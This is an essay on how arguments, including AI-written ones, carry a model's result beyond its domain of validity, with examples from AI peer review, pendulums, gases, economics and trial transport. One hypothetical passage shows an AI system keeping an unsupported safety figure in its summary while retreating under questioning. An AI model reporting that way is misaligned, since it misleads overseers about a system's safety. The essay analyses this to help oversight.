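# Detecting AI-written arguments that go beyond the domain of validity of their models

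## What it means for an argument to leave its model's domain

People who study complicated things usually reason about something simpler in their place. The simpler thing is a model: a set of equations, a toy case, an experiment on mice that stands in for patients. The part of the world that the conclusion is about is the model's target. Any model is accurate for some questions about its target and poor for others. An argument leaves its model's domain when its author reasons correctly inside the model and then announces the result as a fact about a case the model does not cover. The mistake is much older than AI. It matters for the supervision of AI because AI systems now write many arguments of this sort, some of them about whether AI systems are safe, for readers who cannot redo the work. (AI developers call their products models too. That is a different use of the word, and "AI system"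 or "language model" avoids the confusion.)

### Three reviewers who miss the same things

Suppose a company uses three AI reviewers to look for serious errors in research before anyone relies on it. The company asks another AI system whether this is enough. The system writes in its report that each reviewer misses 10% of serious errors, and that an error slips through only if all three miss it. It concludes that only 0.1% of serious errors slip through, so the review process is safe.

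The arithmetic is

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

and it is right if the misses are independent, meaning that one reviewer's failure to spot an error makes the other two no more likely to fail on it.

Suppose instead that 5% of serious errors are of a kind that all three reviewers miss, perhaps because all three learned from much the same text. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 10%, so the figure the argument starts from is still true. Out of 1,000 serious errors, 50 are of the shared kind, and all 50 slip through. Each reviewer misses 100 errors in total and so must miss another 50 among the remaining 950, a rate of about 5.3%. If these other misses are independent, the number that all three reviewers miss is

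950 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.14

which brings the total to about 50 errors in 1,000, or 5%. The AI system's estimate was 1 in 1,000. It is out by a factor of fifty, with a true starting figure and a correct multiplication.

The individual miss rates cannot settle the matter. Three reviewers who each miss 10% could jointly miss anything from none of the errors to 10% of them. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general relation for two checkers with error rates p₁ and p₂. The rate at which both go wrong on the same item is

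p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their errors, and equals zero if the errors are independent. Multiplying the two rates keeps the first term and drops the rest. With error rates of 10% and 5%, the joint rate is 0.5% under independence and can reach 5%, when the weaker checker repeats every error of the better one. In the example above, ρ for any two of the reviewers is about 0.47.

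The setting is realistic enough, since AI peer review already runs at production scale, according to *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026). The 5% is invented, but a shared blind spot of about that size would not be surprising. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of language models and two commercial review tools. The best single system caught 71 errors and all of them together caught 93, so adding reviewers helps, but seven errors got past every system. Multiplying the miss rates of the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard, as the company's report does with its reviewers, predicts that only about one error in 6,500 would get past them all. Litvak cautions that planted errors may not resemble the errors in real papers, so the seven in a hundred does not estimate what a working review process misses,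 but it is harder to dismiss as evidence against independence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, similarly found nine AI judges all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. More accurate reviewers are not necessarily more independent, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher error correlation among the more accurate language models, as well as among those from the same developer.

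Independence is an idealization here, an assumption known to be false of the target but made anyway to keep the model tractable or clear. Many idealizations do no harm. Whether one does depends on the model's domain of validity, the range of cases and questions for which its answers are accurate enough for a stated purpose. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) calls a model adequate if it predicts the relevant features of a system at the required precision. A climate model that gets global temperature right may be adequate for one question and useless for another that depends on local rainfall. Likewise, if the company only needed to know whether fewer than one serious error in ten gets through, the multiplication would give it the right answer even with the blind spot.

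The overseer is the person at the company who decides whether to accept the report. A trusted AI system can also fill this role.

### The form of the argument

*Models in Science*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes learning about a model from learning about its target, and describes moving from one to the other as a kind of translation. For example, engineers who tow a 1:100 scale ship through a tank cannot multiply the water resistance they measure by a hundred to get the resistance on the real ship, because the relation between the two is complicated and nonlinear and needs its own study.

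Written out in full, an argument that makes the passage properly has four lines:

1. In model M, P holds.
2. M is adequate for question Q in domain D.
3. This case lies in D.
4. So P holds here.

In the reviewer example, M is the multiplication and P is the 0.1% joint miss rate. The adequacy premise (line 2) would be that multiplying miss rates gives a good estimate of the share of errors that every reviewer misses, wherever reviewers' misses are close to independent. The applicability premise (line 3) would be that these three reviewers' misses are close to independent. The report contains neither premise and goes directly from the multiplication to the review process. This is a level shift, which means moving from "this holds in the model" to "this holds of the target" with no support for the applicability premise.

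Authors sometimes cover a level shift with a related claim that is true but doesn't support the step. The AI system might have added that the three reviewers come from three developers and never see one another's comments. This means that they work separately, but a reader could easily take it to mean that their errors are independent. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of language models on false claims, using each model's internal activations to determine whether it accepted a claim. Errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was nearly the same (8.9% against 9.8%). With another way of reading the activations, that share was slightly higher for the mixed pairs.

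An argument can also switch to a different question from the one its model answers. Even if the 0.1% figure were sound, it would only be the share of serious errors that get through. Whether the review process is safe also depends on how many serious errors arrive, how much damage each can do, and whether anyone acts on the errors that the reviewers flag, none of which the multiplication takes into account.

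One could avoid the level shift by folding every assumption into the conclusion: if three reviewers each miss 10% of errors, and if their misses are independent, then they jointly miss 0.1%. This conclusion is secure because it no longer makes a claim about the company's reviewers. But the company wanted to know about its reviewers, so someone has to assert that the model fits them. *Escape from model-land* (Thompson and Smith, 2019) argues that results stay relevant only inside the model until someone directly asserts that its assumptions hold "well enough". It also argues that anyone who presents a model's output at face value as a prediction about the world implicitly judges the model's structure to be perfect.

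### Neighbouring errors

A level shift is easy to confuse with an ordinary false premise. Had the AI system written "we have found that these reviewers' misses are independent", it would have been wrong, but the overseer could have disputed this claim about the target or asked for evidence. The difference is harder to see when a methods paragraph begins "assuming independence". This stipulation defines the model, so nobody can refute it by studying the reviewers. If the summary then gives 0.1% without that condition, it presents independence as a fact about the company's reviewers without any argument for it. This is a level shift even though the methods paragraph disclosed the assumption.

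An invalid derivation is a different problem because the mistake is inside the model. If an author multiplied 0.10 by itself three times and got 0.01, anyone with a calculator could find the error.

Going beyond the evidence is not wrong in itself, and forecasters have to do it. In an honest extrapolation, unlike a level shift, the author declares the step and gives reasons for its size. Thompson and Smith point to the 2013 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research. Its climate models generated a 90% interval for global average temperature in 2100. The panel's experts then judged that the real temperature had only about a two-in-three chance of falling inside that interval, which moved tens of percentage points of probability outside the models' range. Their fraction may be wrong, but they stated it, so others can dispute it. The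 three-reviewers report could have done something similar by measuring joint misses on a sample of known errors, saying how that sample differs from the errors that usually come in, and widening its estimate to account for the difference.

### Why checking each step does not find it

The natural way to check an argument is to ask whether each line follows from the ones before. For the reviewers' argument, this means confirming that 0.1 cubed is 0.001, which it is. A second check or a formal proof would only confirm the multiplication again.

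Ord and colleagues give a way to see why this helps so little. They split the soundness of a risk argument into three parts: the background theory is adequate (T), the model built from it is adequate (M), and the calculations are correct (C). The probability that all three hold is

P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

in which P(C) stands by itself, because whether someone calculated correctly does not depend on whether the model was any good. Step-checking pushes P(C) towards 1 and leaves the other two factors where they were. The philosopher Contessa, in *Representation, Interpretation, and Surrogative Reasoning*, makes a related distinction about reasoning from a stand-in to the thing it stands for: such inferences can be valid without being sound. Someone can apply the rules for reading a model perfectly and still come away with a falsehood about the target.

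The leftover doubt can swamp the original number. Ord and colleagues write A for "the argument is sound" and X for the bad outcome, and note that a risk report supplies only P(X | A), whereas its readers need

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose an overseer is 90% confident that the three reviewers' misses are independent and thinks that otherwise the 5% blind spot is about right. The chance that a given serious error gets through is then 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.6%. That is six times the figure in the report, and most of it comes from the possibility that the model does not apply. An estimate as low as 0.1% can rise much further than it can fall, so this doubt matters more than the chance that the reviewers cover one another's gaps unusually well. Ord and colleagues make the same point about very small risk estimates in general.

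Experts can also fail to notice that an argument has left its model's domain. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers at Los Alamos predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. On Ord and colleagues' account, the designers understood the theory, but their model of the reactions left out the contribution of lithium-7, which turned out to supply most of the energy. Experts also missed a gap in the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Part of that argument was that cosmic rays have produced similar collisions throughout history without destroying the Earth. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that anyone able to make this observation lives on a planet that survived, however common destruction may be. Their repaired argument put the risk lower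 than the original had, which shows that a conclusion can be true even when the first argument for it doesn't adequately support it.

A missing applicability premise is also hard to spot, because a reader who examines every line will never come to it. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where the experimenter had deleted information from a paper. In one, the experimenter removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no AI reviewer asked about it. This evidence is suggestive at most, because deleted disclosures in psychology papers differ considerably from level shifts.

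### Why it matters for overseers

An expert who knows the target of a colleague's argument well can notice that the answer is odd without finding an error in the text. Overseers of AI-written research increasingly lack that knowledge. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which AI systems do more and more of the research on whether their successors are safe. They suggest that in the plan's later stages, human researchers would have roughly the same relationship to the work as a funding body has to the results of a grant.

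Research of this kind relies on models throughout. Researchers cannot safely test whether a powerful AI system would cause a catastrophe by giving it the chance to cause one, so they measure stand-ins, such as its answers on honesty tests or the behaviour of smaller systems. They then judge how much these reveal about the system the company plans to release, and that judgement is the applicability premise. Bowkis and colleagues argue that a safety assessment can mislead badly even when each finding in it is right, for instance because the findings all share one doubtful assumption. In most fields later work would expose the mistake, but here the company may have released the system by then.

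Scalable oversight covers methods of supervising AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check unaided. The candidate methods relevant to level shifts are debate between two AI systems before a less informed judge, AI critics that look for flaws, structured argument formats that label assumptions and limits separately, and tests of the argument's model on new cases. Many proposals for scalable oversight break a hard judgement into easier ones. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this removes the difficulty, because some of the pieces will still be questions such as how relevant an experiment is to the system at hand. Breaking up the argument may at least present the overseer with that question, which they then have to answer.

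## How simplifying assumptions set the limits of a model

Most models contain assumptions that their makers know to be false, and these assumptions determine where the model stops working. How an assumption limits the model depends on why the modeller made it. A factor may be too weak to matter, the modeller may care only about cases where it is absent, or the full problem may be too hard to tackle all at once. A modeller may write "assume that" for any of these reasons, and readers can seldom tell which from the sentence alone.

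### The pendulum

A pendulum is a convenient first case because physicists can also solve it without the usual simplification and compare the answers. A weight hangs from a pivot on a light rod of length L. Someone pulls it aside to an angle θ₀ and lets go. Introductory textbooks give the period, the time for one full swing out and back, as

T = 2π√(L/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a one-metre pendulum this comes to 2.01 seconds.

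The derivation starts from the equation of motion

d²θ/dt² = −(g/L) sin θ

and replaces sin θ with θ, measured in radians. The two are almost equal when θ is small. The simplified equation describes an oscillation with the same period however wide the swing, so θ₀ drops out. If one keeps sin θ, conservation of energy leads instead to

T = 4√(L/g) ∫₀^(π/2) dφ / √(1 − k² sin²φ), with k = sin(θ₀/2)

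and expanding this in powers of θ₀ gives the textbook formula times a correction:

T = 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ₀²/16 + 11θ₀⁴/3072 + …)

| Angle of release | True period ÷ formula's period | Formula falls short by |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 1.002 | 0.2% |
| 20° | 1.008 | 0.8% |
| 45° | 1.040 | 3.8% |
| 90° | 1.180 | 15% |
| 170° | 2.44 | 59% |

Small swings are a regime, a range of conditions within which the same factors dominate. The regime has no sharp edge, and the largest swing the formula can be used for depends on its purpose. At a 10° swing the formula is off by about 0.2%, which doesn't matter in a school laboratory, but a clockmaker who used it to choose the pendulum's length would end up with a clock that loses about 2 minutes 45 seconds a day.

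The small-angle derivation doesn't show where its result fails. It replaces sin θ with θ "for small θ" without specifying how small, and the resulting formula for the period doesn't include the amplitude θ₀. Someone who wants the period at 90° therefore has nowhere to enter the angle and gets 2.01 seconds, which looks plausible. Finding the error requires either the correction term θ₀²/16, which comes from the unsimplified equation, or timing a real pendulum.

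The longer formula corrects one false assumption but keeps the others, such as a weightless rod and no air. If the weight hangs from a string instead and someone releases it from 170°, the string goes slack and the weight falls, but the series still gives a period.

### What the assumption is for

*‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory* (Musgrave, 1981) sorts assumptions by their role in a theory. A negligibility assumption states that some factor has a negligible effect on the phenomenon. A domain assumption specifies where the theory applies. A heuristic assumption simplifies an early stage of developing the theory, and later stages are supposed to relax it.

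Caamaño Alegre (2020), in *Controversies on the Empirical Significance of Auxiliary Assumptions*, repeats Musgrave's example of an economist who writes "assume that the budget is balanced". The economist may mean that an unbalanced budget would make no detectable difference, in which case the theory also covers governments with deficits, up to the point where a deficit starts to matter. The economist may instead mean that what follows holds if the budget is balanced, in which case the theory doesn't apply to governments with deficits. Or the assumption may be temporary, in which case the theory doesn't cover those governments until the economist brings in the deficit.

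The 0.1% estimate for three AI reviewers assumes that they err independently, and this assumption can be read in the same ways. As a negligibility assumption, it means that the reviewers' misses may overlap, but too little to alter the estimate. That is a very demanding claim about the company's own reviewers. If all three share a blind spot that covers just one serious error in 1,000, about 0.2% of errors get past all of them, double the estimate. The correlation between any two reviewers is then only about 0.01, far below the 0.26 that Gorbett and colleagues measured on another task.

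If the sentence is a domain assumption, the 0.1% applies only to reviewers who err independently, and the company may or may not have such reviewers. If it is a heuristic assumption, the author will start with independence and add the correlation later, so the 0.1% is an intermediate result that the company should not have received as an answer.

Musgrave conjectured that criticism can push an assumption from the first kind to the second and then to the third, and that nobody notices unless they distinguish the kinds. For example, suppose an AI system's summary states that a company's review process misses 0.1% of serious errors. An overseer objects that AI reviewers tend to share blind spots. The system replies that its result applies only where errors are independent. The overseer asks which reviewers meet that condition, and the system replies that independence is a standard first approximation,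 which future work can refine. Each reply is reasonable on its own, but together they amount to withdrawing the 0.1% claim, which remains in the summary.

A level shift goes in the opposite direction. An assumption starts as a condition or a first step, which needs no evidence, and becomes a claim that what it leaves out is negligible, which does need evidence.

Changing the role of an assumption can also be good science. Newton at first neglected the pull of the planets on one another because it was small. Caamaño Alegre recounts that when astronomers' observations became precise enough to show the error, the assumption became a first step, and Newton then put those pulls back in with his theory of perturbations.

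Mäki (2000), in *Kinds of Assumptions and Their Truth*, accepted much of Musgrave's scheme but made several corrections. He distinguished negligible effects from undetectable ones. A teacher who times a hundred pendulum swings can detect the 0.2% error at 10° and still not care about it. Conversely, a test on 100 known errors would probably include none from the one-in-a-thousand blind spot, although that blind spot doubles the miss rate. Mäki also distinguished domain assumptions from claims about applicability, because a theory may still work where a factor it assumes absent is present but weak. He added joint negligibility, which concerns the combined effect of several factors. Finally, he exempted heuristic assumptions from Musgrave's argument that the truth of assumptions matters. This seems right for a first step that someone is going to replace, and it is a reason to go on and replace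 it.

A useful way to find a model's limits is to paraphrase its simplifying assumptions. Mäki's *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* uses the example of a cannon ball falling through air. The assumption "there is a vacuum" is false, but the physicist means that air resistance affects this fall too little to matter for this purpose. That claim has to be true for the model to apply. It is false for a feather, even though the physicist would write down the same assumption and the same law.

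### When the reason is convenience

Modellers make some assumptions only because the problem would be unsolvable, or much harder, without them. Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, calls these tractability assumptions and would replace Musgrave's category of heuristic assumptions with them. Their convenience depends on the modeller's tools and data, so it doesn't show where the model works.

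Robert Solow's 1957 method measures productivity growth as the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not account for. To weight labour and capital properly, Solow needed marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit. Statistical agencies do not normally record it, so he assumed perfect competition, under which marginal cost equals price. By this measure, US productivity rose in booms and fell in recessions.

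Robert Hall later dropped the assumption. If firms charge μ times marginal cost, Solow's measure exceeds true productivity growth by

(μ − 1) × s × n

where s is labour's share of income and n is the growth of labour relative to capital. Take a mark-up of 20%, a labour share of 70% and a boom in which labour grows 3% more than capital. The measure then shows productivity growth of 0.42% even if there was none. Hall concluded that the assumption had produced at least part of the pattern. Economists had been reading a feature of their model as a feature of the economy.

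Hall needed a convenient assumption of his own, that productivity growth is constant apart from random deviations. He believed that large productivity shocks were unimportant, so Hindriks argues that for him this was a negligibility assumption. Economists who think such shocks drive the business cycle could accept the same equation only as a convenience, if at all, so readers cannot tell from the equation alone which kind of assumption is being made.

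### Whether the assumption can come out

In 1985, Ernan McMullin described Galilean idealization, which is deliberate simplification to make a problem manageable. He distinguished construct idealization, which simplifies the model, from causal idealization, which simplifies the situation itself, as when an experimenter shuts out disturbances (quoted in Bakshi 2022, *Close Idealizations of the Galilean Kind*). In both cases the scientist hopes to put the complications back later, and doing so successfully also shows where the simple model held.

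The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, is an example that Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, discuss. It treats molecules as points that exert no forces on one another. Van der Waals's equation,

(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

puts back the attraction between molecules (a) and the space they take up (b). Setting both to zero recovers the ideal law, and both matter little at low pressure and high temperature.

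With standard values of van der Waals's constants a and b for nitrogen at room temperature, each correction to the ideal gas law is around 0.2% at atmospheric pressure. When the gas is compressed to a hundredth of its volume, the space the molecules take up raises the pressure by about 18% and their attraction lowers it by about 22%, so the ideal law is still within 4%. The corrections are jointly negligible here only because they nearly cancel. At a quarter of that volume they no longer do, and van der Waals's equation puts the pressure nearly 80% above the ideal value. Tests that stopped at a hundredth of the original volume would have given no warning of this error.

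Van der Waals's equation is an idealization too, since it still treats molecules as hard spheres. Luo and Chua argue that this doesn't matter, because nobody has the complete truth to compare a model with, and comparing it with a somewhat more realistic model is enough to find part of its domain of validity.

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes Galilean, minimalist and multiple-models idealization, and *Idealization* (Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, 2014) stresses that each kind has its own justification. A Galilean idealizer regards the model's limits as temporary. A minimalist idealizer keeps only the factors that make the main difference and permanently omits the rest, so a minimalist model may explain why an effect happens but never be useful for calculating its size. Multiple-models idealization uses several models that contradict one another. For example,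 physicists treat the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some questions and as shells of nearly independent particles for others. Even though both are good models, an argument goes wrong if it relies on the accuracy of one to answer a question that requires the other.

According to *Models in Science*, Robert Batterman and Collin Rice hold that some distortions cannot be removed from a model without wrecking it. The modeller then has to look for the model's limits some other way. Luo and Chua describe how physicists once suspected that the singularities in black-hole models were artefacts of assuming perfect symmetry, an assumption nobody could relax step by step. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved by different methods that singularities arise without the symmetry. Where there is no second theory to check against, the modeller can estimate the error from the usual gap between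 the model's predictions and a long record of measurements.

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, uses the word "idealization" more narrowly. For him an approximation is an inexact description of the target. An idealization is another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. His example is a body that falls from rest through a thin medium with friction coefficient k. Its speed is

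v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

Early in a fall through air, v = gt is a good approximation of a body's speed. It becomes an idealization if one starts to reason about a different body, which falls in a vacuum and obeys v = gt exactly. With a drag constant k of 0.1 per second, gt is 5% too high after one second and 58% too high after ten. The body in a vacuum keeps accelerating for ever, while the real one levels off at about 98 metres per second. The approximation only concerned speed near the start, but an author who has switched to reasoning about the body in a vacuum can easily attribute its other properties to the real one.

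A model's results can also be wrong for a system very close to the ideal. Norton takes a sphere of radius 1 and stretches it by inserting an ever longer cylinder in the middle. The ratio of surface to volume approaches 2, which is also the ratio for an infinite cylinder. If he stretches the sphere into an ever longer ellipsoid instead, the shape again becomes an infinite cylinder in the limit, but the ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, because even a very long ellipsoid tapers along its whole length. Using the cylinder's ratio for a very long ellipsoid would therefore give a result about 15% too low, and stretching it further would not close the gap. According to *Models in Science*, the philosopher Ronald Laymon holds that conclusions carry over from an ideal system if real systems behave more like it the closer they come to it. This condition rules out cases like the ellipsoid.

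### "All models are false"

An author can defend a false assumption in a model by saying that every model makes some. The best-known version of this defence comes from the economist Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1953 that "the more significant the theory, the more unrealistic the assumptions". He pointed out that a completely realistic theory of the wheat market would have to include the colour of the traders' eyes, and argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions.

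Mäki distinguishes incompleteness from falsehood in this argument. A theory that leaves out traders' eye colour is incomplete, as every theory must be, but a theory that asserts that traders maximize profit when they don't is false about something it includes. The fact that every theory leaves something out doesn't excuse false claims about what it includes. If unrealistic assumptions were a merit in themselves, economists could improve their theories by assuming that firms try to maximize their losses.

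In his essay, Friedman also takes the more careful position that the question is whether assumptions are "sufficiently good approximations for the purpose in hand", and he allows an economist to treat the same firm as a perfect competitor for one problem and a monopolist for another. His critics hold a similar view and disagree with him mainly about how to tell whether an approximation is good enough. Friedman thought only successful prediction could show this.

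Successful predictions support a model mainly for cases like those already tested. The small-angle formula works well at 5°, 10° and 15°, but these successes are little evidence that it will work at 90°. A correct prediction can also follow from absurd premises. Caamaño Alegre quotes an example from the economist Tony Lawson: all polar bears eat snow, all snow-eaters are white, so all polar bears are white. The conclusion may well be true, but anyone who takes it as support for the second premise will wrongly expect a dog that eats snow to be white.

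A false assumption undermines a model's conclusion only if it affects that conclusion, so "your model is unrealistic" is a weak criticism and "all models are unrealistic" is an equally weak defence. For example, the small-angle model of a pendulum gets the period wrong by 15% when the amplitude is 90°. At that same amplitude, it is still exactly right that a pendulum four times as long takes twice as long to swing, because the correction factor for the period depends on the amplitude and not on the length.

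The direct way to test a false assumption is to replace it with a better one and check whether the conclusion changes. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes the view that an idealization is harmless if removing it would barely change the predictions. When researchers can't remove an idealization, they may try several models with different simplifications. Harris, in *Epistemic value of independent lies*, traces this approach to the biologist Richard Levins in 1966. If the models all give the same result, it probably doesn't depend on any one model's simplifications, but it may still depend on a simplification they share. For example, ten ways of calculating a joint miss rate will agree closely if all ten assume the errors are independent.

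### What is left when the idealization stays

Nancy Cartwright and Angela Potochnik both think that science need not remove all its idealizations, but they differ about what we can learn from an idealized model. In *How the Laws of Physics Lie* (1983), Cartwright argued that the fundamental laws of physics explain a great deal but are false as descriptions of what actually happens. Her later work holds that an idealized case can reveal a capacity, a cause's stable tendency to contribute a certain effect, which persists in messier settings. Gravity pulls on a drifting feather as it does on a cannon ball, but to predict where the feather lands, one also needs to know about the wind and how its force combines with gravity's. Cartwright is much less hopeful about economics. Caamaño Alegre reports her objection that the ideal assumptions there systematically keep results from holding outside the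 model.

Potochnik (2017) argues that the best way to show one causal pattern may be a model that misdescribes nearly everything else, and that scientists who want to understand that pattern have no reason to remove the distortions. She calls idealizations "rampant and unchecked" and does not consider this a failing. Luo and Chua think idealizations are unchecked only by a very strict standard, which requires showing that every omitted feature is unimportant. Physicists do make partial checks, and without them a model's success could be an accident.

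Neither view justifies the 0.1% figure, but they raise different questions about the AI reviewers. On Cartwright's view, a third reviewer has a capacity to catch errors, and we have to ask what the other two already catch before estimating how much it adds. On Potochnik's view, the multiplication captures a real pattern, that fewer errors get through when there are more reviewers, and we have to ask how closely this company's reviewers follow it.

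## When a result may be carried over to a new case

An applicability premise is a claim about the world, so whoever asserts it needs evidence for it. The evidence needed depends on the field. Epidemiologists compare the patients in a trial with the patients a clinic will treat. Chemists calculate how much a new molecule differs from the ones they have tested. Ecologists often lack data of that quality, so they check whether several rough models agree.

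### The question is part of the domain

A model's domain of validity depends on the question the model is used to answer. Suppose forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have a model with which they nearly always predict correctly whether a storm surge, the seawater a hurricane pushes up against the coast, will pass a dangerous height at particular places in the next 48 hours. The philosopher Wendy Parker uses this case to explain her adequacy-for-purpose view, set out in 2020, that nobody can judge a model before saying what it is for, who will use it, by what method and in what circumstances. The forecasters' record covers trained people who follow their usual procedure in a climate like today's. It doesn't cover an insurer who wants to know about surges in 2080, even though the coast and the equations are the same.

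Parker distinguishes a model's success on one occasion from its reliability for a type of use. A climate scientist may reach the right conclusion about what caused the warming since 1950 with a model that would usually mislead her on similar questions. Only reliability helps an overseer, who has to decide before the outcome is known.

The user's method matters because a model's errors can combine with other errors. If an idealization in a weather model amplifies the mistakes forecasters usually make about today's conditions, its forecasts will be poor, but the same model may be adequate for someone with better measurements. Errors can also cancel, as the two corrections for compressed nitrogen nearly did, so a model with inaccurate parts may still be adequate as a whole. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) reports that climate scientists treated some models in a recent generation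 differently depending on the use, giving them less weight, or none, when estimating future warming but not when estimating some other variables.

The best evidence that a model is adequate for a new use is its record in similar uses, but this is often unavailable. For example, a model of how radioactive material would spread from a nuclear reactor is needed before the reactor leaks. Scientists can test the model on other materials at other sites. If those sites were flat and the reactor stands among hills, good results give only weak support for using the model there, and Parker admits that it can be hard to say how weak that support is.

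Joel Katzav objects that climate scientists can rarely establish as much as this view requires. Parker suggests trying a less demanding purpose. A model that can't predict an outcome within a stated margin may still show that the outcome is possible. For example, the company with three AI reviewers could say that its process might let through as few as one serious error in a thousand, which is a much weaker claim than the one in the report.

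*A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis 2026) raises a difficulty that I think is more serious for overseers, because it concerns cases where the people who use data are not the people who generate it.

Her example comes from software for studying microbes, but the problem is general. People who build a model cannot check it against uses they don't know about, so whoever applies the result to a new question has to supply the premise that the model is valid for that question.

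### Why a policy that worked there may fail here

Governments that copy a policy need to know whether it will work in the new place. In *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012), a guide for policymakers, Nancy Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie argue that a good trial shows that a policy worked "there", where the researchers ran it. To conclude that it will work "here", policymakers need two more facts, which Cartwright also sets out in *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013). The policy must be able to play the same causal role in both places, and the other conditions it needs to work, called support factors, must be present "here" for at least some people.

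Hardie (2012) gives the example of security cameras. If cameras reduce crime by helping the police catch offenders, enough police must be nearby to make an arrest likely. If they work by deterrence, it may not matter whether a court would accept the footage. A trial that only measures the fall in crime doesn't show how the cameras reduced it, so a council that reads it won't know which conditions to check for in its own streets.

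Sometimes a policy uses up the support factors it depends on. In the 1980s, Tennessee ran a large randomized trial in which children in smaller classes learned more. When California cut class sizes statewide in 1996, its schools suddenly needed thousands of extra teachers and classrooms. Many of the new teachers were not fully qualified, and the benefits were much less clear than in Tennessee.

An average effect also depends on how common the support factors are. Suppose cameras cut car theft by 20% on streets that the police can reach quickly and have no effect elsewhere. If thefts are spread evenly and 60% of a town's streets are within quick reach, a trial there will find a cut of 12%. In a town where 10% of streets are within quick reach, the same cameras will cut theft by only 2%. The trial measured the 12% correctly, but that number depends on the town's mixture of streets. To recalculate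 it for another town, someone has to know that police response matters and count the streets there that the police can reach quickly.

### Reweighting a trial

The computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when such a recalculation is legitimate. In their main example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles, estimate the effect of a treatment in each age group, and want to know its effect in New York City, where people are older. The transport formula is

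P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here z is the age group, y is the outcome, and do(x) means that someone sets the treatment to x, as in a trial, instead of observing who takes it. The asterisk marks quantities for New York. The formula weights the trial's age-specific results by New York's age distribution.

Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in the young and by 2 in the old. If 80% of the trial's participants are young, the average effect in the trial is

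0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 points

and in a population that is only 20% young it is

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 points.

Using 8.4 points as the effect for the second population overstates it by more than a factor of two, even though the trial contains no mistake.

The step from 8.4 to 3.6 depends on each age group responding the same way in both places. If most older people in the second population take another medicine that blocks the treatment, the effect among older people there might be zero, which would make the overall average 2 points. Neither the trial nor a census of ages would reveal this.

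Pearl and Bareinboim show the assumption in a diagram. They draw an arrow from each cause to its effect and add a square marker pointing at every variable whose mechanism may differ between the populations. In the age example, a marker points at age but none points at the outcome. The applicability premise is that the outcome's mechanism is the same in both populations, which the diagram represents by leaving the outcome unmarked. A critic can dispute this premise by adding a marker there.

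Researchers can't determine from data alone where the markers go. In a variation on the example, they have no record of age and use language skill instead, which is correlated with age but doesn't influence the treatment's effect. Suppose all the young people in the trial have low skill and all the old people have high skill, so the effect is 10 points in the low-skill group and 2 in the high-skill group. In the new population, 80% have high skill, and the researchers would have the same data under either of two explanations. If people there are older, reweighting by skill correctly gives 3.6 points. If they are as young as the trial's population but learn languages earlier, the true effect is still 8.4 points, and reweighting makes the estimate worse.

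The formula also needs a variable that the treatment doesn't affect. A drug can't change a patient's age, but it may change their cholesterol. If cholesterol is on the path from drug to heart disease, the ordinary formula gives the wrong answer, because one has to weight by patients' cholesterol levels once they are on the drug.

Pearl and Bareinboim also explain why papers rarely state such a premise explicitly. Listing threats to a result makes an author look careful, while stating an assumption attracts criticism, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". A paper may therefore list many limitations without giving any reason to think that its result carries over.

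### When a group was never studied

Reweighting makes some participants count for more. In the example above, each older participant counts four times, because older people make up 20% of the trial and 80% of the population. If a trial of 1,000 people included only ten older ones, each would have to count eighty times, and those ten people would determine most of the answer. If it included none, reweighting would be impossible, because the weight would be 0.8 divided by zero.

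The average effect in the population is then

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × e = 2 + 0.8e

where e is the effect in the old. The trial contains no information about e. Since a recovery rate can't change by more than 100 points, the average could be anything from −78 to 82 points. A larger trial of young people would pin down the 10 more precisely and leave that range almost as wide.

Every relevant kind of person in the target population must have had some chance of being in the trial, a condition statisticians call positivity. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) notes that researchers have to use their knowledge of the subject to judge whether this condition holds. A trial that recruited in only one region may still be informative about another if location does not affect the outcome. If everything that kept people out of the trial does affect the outcome,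 the conclusion must be limited to people who could have joined. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) likewise requires either a narrower target population or further assumptions when a trial has excluded a group by design.

Gaps are easy to overlook when they involve combinations of characteristics. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) includes an application to opioid addiction treatment in which the trial did not cover Hispanic women with a history of using both amphetamines and benzodiazepines. A trial can include plenty of people with each of these characteristics but nobody with all of them, so a table that lists the characteristics one by one would show no gap.

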